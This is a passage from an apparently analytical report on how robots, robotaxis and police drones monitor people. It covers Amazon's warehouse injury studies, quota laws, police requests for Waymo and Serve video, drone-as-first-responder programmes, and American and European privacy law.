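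Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the work, and dropped the trial on that team's advice. Core AI found that people who handled more items had fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. It suggested that slower workers might have a higher "frailty", meaning an intrinsic likelihood of injury. In its report, Core AI acknowledged two serious weaknesses. It had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work, and it could not follow individuals over time, so it could not rule out that people were slow because they were already hurt.

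Another team, Project Elderwand, proposed the limit of 1,940 picks per shift and estimated that it would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The limit would cut the average number of picks by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion. The same document also includes an estimate that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9% for every 100 extra items, which would imply a reduction of only 3 to 4%. Amazon tried enforcing the limit with automatic breaks and said this was ineffective. A company witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit, so the trial did not test whether the limit would prevent injuries.

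A 2021 trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state produced a larger effect. Injuries to muscles and joints halved when pickers spent at least a quarter of the shift on another task. Their average speed dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its original level. The trial lasted about three months at one site, but it suggests that an employer can reduce the harm from repetition without giving up the robots or much output.

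Amazon calls Soteria flawed and points to a ruling in Washington State. After six weeks of testimony, a judge cancelled the state's safety citations against the company and held that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling does not show that the pace was safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, criticised the Senate report for relying mainly on interviews. Committee staff interviewed 135 workers who chose to come forward, a tiny fraction of Amazon's workforce. The internal studies are stronger evidence because Amazon's own analysts wrote them, though the committee saw only the documents the company handed over.

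### Drones and robots that watch workplaces

Warehouses monitor workers mostly through equipment they have to touch, such as scanners and workstation screens. In *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, Rosenblum (2026) reported on internal documents that a Canadian labour board had obtained about Amazon's tracking of workers. Robots that bring shelves to workers add to these records even without filming anyone, because a worker who stands in one place all day is easier to time.

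Machines used for other tasks could also record workers. IKEA first used drones to count stock when no one was in its warehouses, and in 2024 it introduced a version that flies while people are working. Builders use drones to photograph construction sites and check progress against the plans. The people on site may appear in the pictures, which an employer could use to check on them. These uses don't show that workers behave differently when a drone is overhead. Showing that would require comparing the same site with and without the drone.

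Inspectors also use drones. In 2018 OSHA allowed its staff to fly camera drones over workplaces if the employer consented and people on site knew beforehand, but it did not require the workers' consent.

### Quota laws and the right to be consulted

By the end of 2024, four US states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas. California's law, in effect since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who suspect that a quota does so can ask for their own speed records from the previous 90 days. New York's similar law took effect in June 2023, and since June 2025 the state has also required large warehouses to run programmes to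 reduce strain injuries.

These laws do not set a maximum speed. An employer can still demand 400 items an hour if it discloses the figure and leaves time for breaks and safe working. The laws also depend on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under its law, and the company said it had no fixed quotas. A worker judged against colleagues may be unable to learn the required speed in advance, which is the information the law was meant to provide. A federal bill proposed in 2024 would go further by banning employers from tracking the seconds between scans, according to The Nation (2024).

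OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as the duty to guard dangerous machinery, and on an employer's broad duty to keep the workplace free of serious hazards. Those rules are better suited to robots that might run someone over than to robots that contribute to gradual injuries, such as a worn-out shoulder. OSHA also has no standard on repetitive strain, and The Nation notes that it can't adopt one unless Congress authorises it. The maximum fine was just over $16,000 per serious violation at the time of the Senate report.

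Under a 1989 EU directive, employers must consult workers or their representatives about the health and safety effects of new technology before introducing it. In Germany, a works council (a body that employees elect) must also agree before an employer introduces technical equipment to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides.

Workers and regulators have also used data protection law to challenge this kind of monitoring, with mixed results. In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million. The measures it held unlawful included records of scanner inactivity as short as one minute and an alert for items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart. It objected that workers might have to justify every short interruption. The same year, a court in Hanover allowed Amazon to keep collecting continuous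 performance data at a German warehouse, accepting that the company needed the data to manage the flow of goods.

### Consent by contract

Warehouse workers have agreed to work around robots and are paid for it, unlike the pedestrians in Seoul who stepped aside for delivery robots. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they accept the pace, because the employer can raise it after they have signed. Workers with few other jobs nearby may also feel unable to refuse. A pedestrian who dislikes a robot can cross the road without anyone recording the delay or issuing a warning.

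Workers nevertheless have more ways to object than most pedestrians. They know which company set the rule, and they can ask for their records, complain to a safety inspector or organise. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at a New York warehouse accused Amazon of ignoring state safety laws and won a state investigation. Their power to do this came from state law and from acting together, not from their contract with Amazon.

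## Robotaxis and delivery robots as street cameras

Someone who walks past a robotaxi may not notice its cameras, and the car is gone before they could ask about them. Amazon's warehouse workers, by contrast, know which company is timing them. Companies install the robotaxi's cameras so that the car can drive, not to enforce a rule on passers-by. The traffic-light camera in Calo's example influences drivers because they know they may get a ticket, whereas a robotaxi's video helps to enforce a rule only if somebody, usually a police officer, later uses it for that.

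### What the cars record and keep

Self-driving cars need cameras because lidar (laser ranging) and radar measure where things are but can't tell a red light from a green one. Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car* lists reading traffic lights and detecting construction zones among the uses of its outside cameras. The company's latest Jaguars carry up to 29 cameras. In January 2026, *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, put Waymo's fleet at about 3,067 vehicles. If each had 29 cameras, the fleet would have about 89,000.

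Waymo records video inside the car on every trip, according to its August 2026 privacy policy. It records sound inside only when a rider is talking to support staff or has switched the microphones on. Waymo uses outside microphones to detect sirens and says it limits how much human speech they pick up.

The car has to process these images to drive, but it does not need to keep them for long. Waymo keeps some for other purposes, such as making maps, testing its software and settling disputes.

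Waymo doesn't publish how long it keeps video. In its policy, it promises only to hold personal information no longer than reasonably necessary for purposes that include investigations, safety and product improvement. Serve Robotics told reporters that it "routinely deleted" its delivery robots' camera feeds, with exceptions, according to Government Technology's *Do food delivery robots share footage with law enforcement?*.

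A robotaxi records many places briefly, while a shop's security camera records one place all day. If a robotaxi from the fleet passes a doorway every 20 minutes and has it in view for 10 seconds, the fleet films that doorway less than 1% of the time. A burglar is unlikely to be caught that way, but nobody can avoid the cameras by learning where they are. The police can also ask one company for video of streets all over a city, instead of going from shop to shop.

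### How police obtain the video

Police in Chandler, Arizona, sought video from Waymo after a driver hit a cyclist and fled, leaving him in critical condition. Voice Media Group reports that a home security camera had recorded a damaged black Jeep Patriot, but not its number plate. Officers ruled out the Jeeps they found nearby, and a public appeal produced nothing useful. According to Gizmodo, a detective then drafted a warrant for Waymo's video, and a judge signed it.

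San Francisco police sought video from Waymo cars after someone murdered an Uber driver in December 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023) reports that detectives studying local surveillance footage noticed several Waymos driving by around the time in question. A sergeant sought a warrant for hours of the cars' video from that morning. The police had reason to think the cars had filmed a suspect's vehicle, but the cars would also have filmed everyone else along their routes.

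The Los Angeles police posted video from a Waymo robotaxi on YouTube to find a driver who had hit a pedestrian, 404 Media reports in *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The clip still carried Waymo's confidentiality label. 404 Media adds that police have also requested footage from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned.

In the one well-documented case involving delivery robot video, the victim was the robot's owner. In 2023 two people tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles. Serve gave the police video both voluntarily and after a subpoena, and a court convicted the two, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. Serve had met the police beforehand to "open a line of communication". The police said they received robot video only when the robot company was the victim of a crime, according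 to Quintana (2023), *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”*.

The police in these cases used three legal routes, which require different levels of approval.

| Route | Who has to approve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence | Waymo video in Chandler and San Francisco |
| Subpoena | Often only a prosecutor or court clerk, on a lower standard | Serve video of the attempted theft |
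| Voluntary handover | Nobody outside the company | Serve video given before the subpoena |

Waymo says it generally requires police to get a warrant or court order. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests without a valid legal basis, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. American law may not always require as much. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, although the Supreme Court narrowed this rule in 2018 for mobile phone location records. People also have little legal expectation of privacy on a public street. Police could therefore argue that a subpoena is enough to obtain a robotaxi's street video. They could also cite the automobile exception, which lets officers search a vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause. Passers-by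 are therefore protected partly by a policy that Waymo can change.

### Victims who needed the footage

The cases of the cyclist in Chandler and the pedestrian in Los Angeles are good reasons to let police have the video. When a driver flees, a passing car with high-resolution cameras may have filmed the number plate even if no witness read it. Video can also clear a suspect.

Hit-and-run victims near Phoenix have had trouble getting this help. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes a 2023 crash in Chandler in which a driver hit a Waymo carrying two passengers and fled. One passenger photographed the number plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its video, never received it, and let the case go inactive. Other cases in the area ended similarly. Waymo cites privacy, which is a weak reason to withhold video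 of a car hitting its own passengers. The company could volunteer the video, as Serve did.

Missy Cummings, who studies self-driving cars at George Mason University, suspects that companies fear the video would reveal "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. She offered no evidence that this was Waymo's reason. But when a robotaxi is involved in a crash, the company holding the best evidence may also be partly to blame. The police could have sought warrants, but officers may not spend the time on a minor collision.

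Police can lose video evidence if they wait too long to request it. In January 2026 a burglar took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, stole some men's shorts and left in the same car. When the police served a warrant in April, Waymo had already deleted the cabin video, and the faces in the outside video were blurred, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). The rider's account details did not lead to a suspect either. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*, reported that city police sometimes get warrants to tow cars that may have filmed a crime, to preserve the recording.

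Carscoops reports that Waymo always blurs faces in its outside video, but Waymo tells Europeans that the data it processes may include faces and number plates, so it evidently holds clearer images at some stage. How long it keeps them matters more to passers-by than the number of cameras.

### When the company calls the police

Waymo insists on a warrant when the police approach it, but on 6 July 2026 it contacted the police itself. Two 15-year-olds were riding in a Waymo in San Mateo, California, allegedly drinking and shooting water beads out of the window with a toy gun. According to the police account in NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and contacted them. Mehta, in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, says that software raised the alarm but a remote employee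 watching the live camera feeds decided to call, and that remote staff sent the car to a parking lot to wait.

The caller reported a "firearm" and possibly intoxicated passengers, so officers approached the two teenagers with guns drawn. They released the teenagers to their parents and waited for the cabin video before deciding on charges. A person in the car could probably have told that the gun was a toy, but someone watching a video feed had less to go on.

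The security expert Bruce Schneier compared cabin cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the rear-view mirror. A human driver might also have called the police. But riders can see a driver, and a glance leaves no recording. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told NPR that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private".

The cabin cameras, unlike the outside ones, are partly there to enforce rules. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* lists checking that riders follow in-car rules as one of their uses. InsideEVs described five friends who squeezed into one car on Halloween. A remote support worker told them over the speakers that the cameras showed too many people in the car, and that it would not go on until one of them got out.

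Waymo stated in an earlier version of its privacy policy that it used riders' information to handle problems including fraud, collisions, disputes and broken customer agreements. The August version adds security threats, abuse and illegal activity. It also allows the company to disclose information to protect the rights, property or safety of "others", which gives Waymo wide discretion to report people.

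### How many requests there are

Waymo does not publish how often police ask for its video or how often it complies. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* cites a count of at least nine search warrants in San Francisco and Arizona. The real number may be much higher, because courts often issue gag orders that bar a company from discussing a warrant.

Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. NPR reports that these figures include Waymo, but Google's *Global requests for user information* has no separate figure for Waymo, so it doesn't show how often police asked for robotaxi video.

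### The cars burned in June 2025

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), people attacked a row of parked Waymos, smashing windows, slashing tyres, painting anti-ICE slogans and setting the cars on fire, according to Time. Waymo counted at least six vandalized cars (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*).

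Anger about surveillance may have been one motive for the attacks on Waymo cars in Los Angeles. That April, 404 Media had reported that the city's police had used Waymo video, and NPR describes the attackers as apparently angry that police could use what the cars recorded. Anne, an activist with the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel, told Gazetteer SF that the cars were "drones on the ground" that went around filming, but she was explaining hostility to Waymo in general and did not claim to speak for the people in Los Angeles. There is no evidence that police obtained Waymo video of the protests.

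The slogans point to a different grievance. Those quoted in L.A. Taco's *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025) were about ICE and Latino solidarity, and neither mentions cameras. Mathews lists Lime electric scooters alongside the Waymos, and people have attacked robotaxis when no immigration protest was under way. During Lunar New Year, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown broke a Waymo's windows and set off fireworks inside (Fortune, 2024). An empty car is an easy target because attacking it injures no driver, and a burning one makes a striking picture. Without interviews with the people who burned the Waymos, one can say only that surveillance made the cars more disliked and that the crowd might have burned them anyway.

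### Do people behave differently near the cameras?

There is little direct evidence that the cameras change what people do. The pedestrian in Chicago who got out of a delivery robot's way remembered its cameras, but also its headlights. The five friends on Halloween faced a direct order, which would probably have worked without a camera. NPR cites a Pew Research Center poll from July 2026 in which 71% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable in a driverless car, but that discomfort may come from fear of a crash.

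Many people have misbehaved in front of the cameras, including the San Mateo teenagers and the San Francisco burglar, who did so inside the cars. Near Phoenix, 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. Per mile driven, that was 2.4 times the rate for other drivers in the county. Waymo says the gap may exist because it reports crashes more consistently than other people do. The cameras did not stop those 43 drivers from fleeing, but the figures can't show how many others stayed because of the cameras.

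These cases all come from police files and news reports, which don't record people who take another street to avoid being filmed or stay away from a protest. Research on other kinds of surveillance has found such chilling effects, but nobody appears to have measured them around robotaxis. A city expecting its first fleet could survey protesters before and after the cars arrive.

### The same recording in Europe

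In the United States, disputes over street footage usually start when the police ask for it. Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal basis even to record identifiable people. For mapping and testing, Waymo relies on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people it films. In Germany, Waymo LLC and its German subsidiary share responsibility for most of the data processing.

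European law doesn't stop police from getting the video. Waymo's European terms allow it to comply with enforceable requests, and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime. In Britain, a company that needs to use personal data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime can do so without weighing its interests against those of the people concerned. Waymo may also send European data to the United States, where authorities could obtain it with a warrant.

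Europeans on the pavement have the right to ask Waymo for a copy of their data, object to its use, request its deletion and complain to a regulator. British residents can use a form to request images from the cars' outside cameras. Waymo answers access requests with about 30 seconds of blurred video from the time and place the person gives, so a request helps only someone who noticed the car and remembers when it passed.

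## Police drones sent to emergency calls

In a drone as first responder programme, a police force keeps camera drones ready on rooftops and sends them to emergency calls, where they often arrive before officers. Police can choose where and when these drones film, whereas they have to ask the company for a robotaxi's video, and the car may have passed the spot at the wrong moment. The drones are mainly used to inform officers, but people on the ground may also act differently if they notice a drone or know that one might come.

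In 2018, Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, started the first programme to send police drones to emergency calls. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) counted more than 25,000 missions by May 2026.

### From the call to the landing

A drone can take off while the caller is still on the line. In Chula Vista, an officer called a teleoperator listens to emergency calls in a control room through software named Live911 and sees each caller's location on a map. The teleoperator can send a drone without waiting for a dispatcher to assign the call to a patrol car. According to CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a US Justice Department-linked guide for police forces, operators usually weigh the type of call, the distance, the weather, and whether another call needs the drone more.

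UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprint of a mid-2026 newspaper report, describes a drone lifting off from the roof of police headquarters and climbing to 200 or 300 feet (60 to 90 metres). The main model is about three feet across and carries zoom and thermal cameras and a parachute. A pilot at a desk flies it to the address and sends live video to officers' phones and car computers. According to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, the pilot can also phone the caller to ask questions and may then close the call without sending anyone.

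The drone records throughout the flight, but the department lets operators tilt the camera down only over the scene of the call. On the way back, they point it at the horizon by default. This limits filming of the gardens directly below, though from 250 feet the camera still films roofs and streets further off. The department keeps the video for between 30 days and three years, depending on the type of incident. After each flight it publishes the route and the reason for the flight, but not the video.

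Software is taking over the flying of police drones. Chula Vista also owns a drone that launches from a box, navigates and returns by itself. In Miami Beach, an officer who wants backup at a traffic stop can request a drone that takes off automatically and follows the location signal from the officer's body camera, although pilots there still fly most missions by hand. Elsewhere, a gunshot detector can trigger the launch. When the flying is automated, the operator only watches the video and decides how to respond, and one operator can supervise several drones at once.

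### Federal permission to fly out of sight

The FAA's ordinary rules require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, so a police force needs a waiver to fly one from a desk indoors. Chula Vista was the first city to get a waiver, in May 2019, and could then fly up to three miles from its launch site. A second site that August extended coverage to about a third of the city's area, where nearly 70% of priority calls originated. Coverage reached the whole city in November 2021, when the department opened two sites in the east.

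The FAA simplified the waiver process in April 2025. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026) describes two tiers. A force can fly at up to 200 feet close to buildings, where other aircraft are unlikely to be, or at up to 400 feet if it has equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. Approval used to take up to several months but now sometimes takes a few weeks, according to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*.

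The FAA granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, about 12 a month. Over the next ten months, more than 1,000 public safety agencies received one, roughly 100 a month. Lipton (2026) reported these figures in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The two figures don't match exactly because one counts waivers and the other counts agencies, some of which may have been replacing an older approval. An agency can also hold a waiver without running a programme. CJTTEC estimated that about 1,700 American agencies used drones but only several dozen sent them to emergency calls. New programmes are still starting, including one that Phoenix launched for its police and fire departments in December, according to O'Kelley (2026), in *Phoenix police and fire departments launch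 drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes*.

### Getting there sooner

The best-supported benefit of police drones is that they reach the scene before officers do. The effects of arriving earlier are harder to show, because most police forces publish their own averages without comparing them with similar calls that did not get a drone.

| Programme | Drone arrives after | Officers arrive after | Weakness |
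|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, when the drone came first | 97 seconds | Not given | Omits every call where officers were faster |
| Chula Vista, urgent calls in 2024 | About 3.5 minutes | Nearly 8 minutes | Operators chose which calls got a drone |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 4.6 minutes (median) | 12.3 minutes (median) | Unclear what researchers randomised |

The two Chula Vista figures for drones differ largely because one averages only the flights in which the drone arrived first, which makes the drones look faster.

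KGTV reported before the launch that Oceanside, up the coast from Chula Vista, expected its drones to cut the average response time from about five minutes to between 60 and 90 seconds. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that the pilot scheme halved response times for top-priority calls. If the starting point was still five minutes, the gain was smaller than forecast. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the drones' effect from that of other changes at the time, such as in staffing.

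Orlando tested drones more than 900 times in the eight months before it launched its drone unit in June 2026, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). The number of flights shows that officers found uses for the drones, but not whether anyone got help sooner.

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer at the University of South Carolina, ran a randomised trial with the police in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026. The university calls it the world's first randomised trial of these programmes. Its article *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports that almost half of the 652 flights arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. When both a drone and an officer went, the drone arrived first about 74% of the time. The university doesn't say whether he randomised calls, hours or districts, so it is unclear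 how far the trial rules out pilots having picked the calls that suited drones.

Pilots decided that no officer needed to attend after 19.5% of the flights. In Chula Vista, the figure since 2018 is 18.5% (4,629 of about 25,000 missions). Officers would otherwise have had to drive to these calls, unless the pilots sent drones to minor incidents that would have ended by themselves. Mourtgos also found faster responses to calls that no drone attended, which he attributes to the time that drones saved officers. But 19.5% of 652 flights is about 127 calls, fewer than one a day in a county of about a million people. That alone is unlikely to have made patrols noticeably faster.

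*Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), a trial registered by the San Francisco police, has a clearer design. A pilot who receives a suitable low-priority call flips a coin to decide whether a drone will handle it. The department planned to run the trial from May to the end of August 2026 and to compare waiting times, the time taken to close a call, and how calls ended. It also chose a second district without drones as a control. Pilots flip the coin themselves and may have views about which calls are worth a flight, so the trial depends on them accepting the result of each toss. The registry entry, last updated in April, contains no results.

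Evidence of effects on crime is much weaker. CLJC, a criminal justice centre at UC Berkeley's law school, reviewed the research in February 2026 for the city's police oversight board. It found good support for faster arrival but no peer-reviewed study showing that drones reduce crime. In San Francisco, one measure of solved cases improved by 10 percentage points for crimes where police often used drones and by 67.3 points for a control group without drones. The control group's improvement is so large that something else must have changed, so the comparison provides little evidence either way.

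A drone pilot can describe an assault in progress but can't stop it. Chula Vista's acting police chief, Dan Peak, said that for emergencies "you still need a real police officer to show up". The COPS Office, part of the Justice Department, says the city is unusually well suited to drones, partly because its weather is mild and dry.

### Preventing a needless armed encounter

The police's strongest argument for drones is that they can show whether a reported weapon is real. In 2019 a witness in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun outside a taco restaurant. A drone was overhead in about 90 seconds, and its teleoperator saw the man light a cigarette with the "gun", so officers approached knowing it was a lighter. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow beside a road. WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026) reports that a drone arrived in 57 seconds and showed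 a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at cars, so the police downgraded their response.

American officers have killed people in similar circumstances. In 2016, an officer in El Cajon, near Chula Vista, shot dead Alfred Olango, who was holding a vaping device. The retired captain who designed Chula Vista's drone programme presented it as a response to that death, although DroneXL (2024) notes that the department had begun exploring drones almost a year before the shooting.

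Peak says drones have prevented many shootings. Nobody can check this from individual cases, because the officers might have recognised the lighter once they arrived. Drones could plausibly prevent shootings, since an officer who knows in advance that a person has no gun has less reason to draw one, but CLJC rates the evidence as anecdotal. A remote viewer can also make things worse, as when the Waymo employee in San Mateo reported a toy gun as a firearm.

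Researchers could test the claim in Chula Vista, where the drone pilot works from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., Monday to Thursday. They could compare how often officers pointed or fired a gun on weapon calls in the hour before the pilot's shift ends and in the hour after. The two hours would differ in other ways, such as how dark it was, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a collection of success stories.

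### Who lives under the flights

Drones spend far more time over some neighbourhoods than others. In 2024 Wired analysed more than 22 million flight coordinates from Chula Vista. The average flight crossed 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera, according to Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*. Drones spent ten times longer over a typical block in the working-class and largely immigrant west than over one in the east.

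Part of the difference reflects where the police put the launch sites. The sites did not cover the whole city until November 2021, and the earlier ones served the areas with the most priority calls. Because drones respond to calls, neighbourhoods that call the police more often will also see more of them. A fairer measure would divide the minutes drones spend over each neighbourhood by the number of calls from it, though this would still overlook people along the route who had not called the police.

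Wired could not link about one in ten flights to an emergency call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that the label "unknown problem" in the flight log had confused people. The label can mean, for example, that a caller screamed and said nothing else. The department has since begun describing calls more clearly.

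Police often send drones to less dramatic calls than the ones they describe in public. Government Technology found that disturbances involving a person made up nearly 12% of drone dispatches, mental health evaluations 6% and domestic violence 5%. Molina said the department had cut back on some types of call because of privacy concerns, and its mission totals support this. The department took 28 months to go from 10,000 to 20,000 missions, about 4,300 a year, but 22 months to fly the next 5,000, about 2,700 a year.

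Residents can complain, but mainly to the department that flew the drone. They have more influence through a California law, AB 481, which requires police to announce plans to acquire equipment such as drones, adopt a policy before acquiring it, and report on its use each year. The city council votes on whether the police have complied, and Chula Vista's council approved the latest report unanimously. Ortiz (2026) reported in October, in *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, that rapid adoption elsewhere in the state has provoked a public backlash over surveillance without warrants.

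Outsiders have had difficulty checking what the drones record. Arturo Castañares, who publishes the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked for a month of video to test the department's assurance that it did not spy on residents. The department refused, saying that all the video was investigative. In December 2023 a California appeals court rejected that claim. It reasoned that some flights, such as those to look at a stranded motorist or a mountain lion, might not involve a crime. After about four years of litigation, a court ordered the city to hand over video and pay his legal fees.

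### Loudspeakers, crowds and gardens

Police can use some drones to give orders as well as to watch. Chula Vista's drones carry speakers and lights, and early in the Covid-19 pandemic the city's officers used drones to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments. CJTTEC notes that most speakers work one way, so people on the ground can hear an instruction but can't ask a question or explain. The drone also has to hover low enough for people to hear it.

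Instructions broadcast from a drone work only if people understand them. In August 2024, New York City's emergency management department flew drones to warn people in basement flats about flooding. Residents mocked the computer-generated Spanish message, which Spanish speakers found almost incomprehensible. The city also flew drones over its beaches that summer to look for sharks and struggling swimmers.

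Police have also sent drones to watch crowds. In 2023 the New York police said they would use them to check complaints about large backyard parties over the Labor Day weekend. Chula Vista received federal permission in February 2025 to fly near its amphitheatre during concerts. Flights over a planned event are hard to reconcile with the assurance that police only send drones to calls, since the police choose the event in advance. Florida's statute allows police drones for purposes other than emergency calls, and since 2021 one exception has let police use them to view crowds of 50 or more people. Orlando's police, however, say that Florida law allows drones only in response to specific emergency calls, according to FOX 35's *Orlando police launch drone program to speed emergency response*.

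Local inspectors also use drones to look for unauthorised building or rubbish. In Michigan, Long Lake Township hired a drone operator to photograph the property of Todd and Heather Maxon, whom it accused of storing junk cars in breach of an earlier settlement. The Maxons argued that this was an illegal search. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because a court hearing a civil zoning case could use the photographs even if taking them had been illegal. It did not decide whether the township had needed a warrant. In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Sonoma County, California, on behalf of residents who objected to similar flights. The county had first looked for illegal cannabis growing, then widened its inspections.

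### What American law says about looking from the air

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search a home or the yard beside it. But the Supreme Court has held that looking down from an aircraft may not be a search.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara received a tip that a man was growing marijuana in his yard, behind a ten-foot fence. They flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants and photographed them. By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court found that this was not a search, because any member of the public flying there could have seen the same thing.

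In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The police won again, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Four relied on federal rules that allowed helicopters to fly that low. Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, asked instead whether people flew at that height often enough that Riley could not reasonably expect privacy from above.

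Under O'Connor's test, a householder's objection to a police drone depends on how often the public flies at that height. Few planes fly at 200 feet over a suburb, which helps the householder. But hobbyists and delivery companies fly drones there, and the householder's claim weakens as those flights increase, even though the householder never agreed to them. Thermal cameras may be easier to challenge. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they scanned it from the street with a thermal imager, a device the public did not generally use.

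The U.S. Supreme Court has not decided a case about a police drone, and states can protect privacy more than the Court requires. In 2024, Alaska's highest court ruled that the state constitution required troopers to get a warrant before photographing a man's yard from a plane with a zoom lens. More than a dozen states require warrants for at least some police drone flights, but they usually make exceptions for emergencies, which can allow most flights to urgent calls without a warrant.

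The main ruling on continuous surveillance concerned planes. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company whose aircraft photographed about 32 square miles of the city once a second, for at least 40 hours a week in daylight. Each person appeared as a single pixel, too small to show a face, but analysts could follow someone from a crime scene to a front door and then look for the same person on street cameras. The company normally kept the images for 45 days.

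In 2021 the federal appeals court for the region ruled 8–7, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, that using these records without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority relied on the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on mobile phone location records. Weeks of records can reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, rather than just the single journey police would see by following them for a few minutes.

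That ruling applies in Maryland and Virginia, so it binds the police in Montgomery and Fairfax counties but not those in California. A drone that visits one address for ten minutes resembles the plane in *Ciraolo* much more than the planes over Baltimore. As a police force stores more drone footage and makes it easier to search, its drones become more like the Baltimore planes. Lipton reports that drones from Flock Safety, which sells police cameras, can already read number plates, so a force could use them to log the movements of every car they pass.

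### France and the European Union

French courts stopped the police from using drones until parliament passed a law allowing it. During the first Covid lockdown in spring 2020, police in Paris and other cities flew drones to find people breaking the rules, and used loudspeakers on some of them to tell people to go home. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, sued over the flights in Paris. On 18 May the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ordered the police to stop because the drones could fly low enough and zoom in far enough to identify people, which meant the police were processing personal data without legal authorisation.

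The Paris police then added software that blurred people before officers saw the video, and kept flying drones over demonstrations. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État ordered them to stop these flights too, because the software had to process the clear images to blur them, so the police were still collecting personal data. Parliament tried to give the police the legal authority they lacked through a security law, but the Constitutional Council struck down the drone provisions in May 2021 because they allowed too much surveillance with too few safeguards.

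A narrower law followed in January 2022, allowing police to use drones for listed purposes, including preventing terrorism, policing gatherings that risk serious disorder, and watching borders. A prefect, the state's representative in each area, must authorise the flights for a set place and period. The drones may not record sound or use automated face recognition. Police must delete images within seven days unless they need them for legal proceedings, whereas Chula Vista may keep some video for three years.

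In France, each authorisation for police drone flights is a written order, so people can challenge it in court before or during the flights. In July 2023, judges in Pau suspended an order that covered part of the Spanish border. In the United States, people who object to a drone sent to an emergency call usually learn of the flight afterwards, if at all.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. The Act defines the practice as identifying people at a distance, without significant delay, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The ban therefore covers cameras on drones as well as fixed cameras.

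Police may still use live recognition to find missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused.

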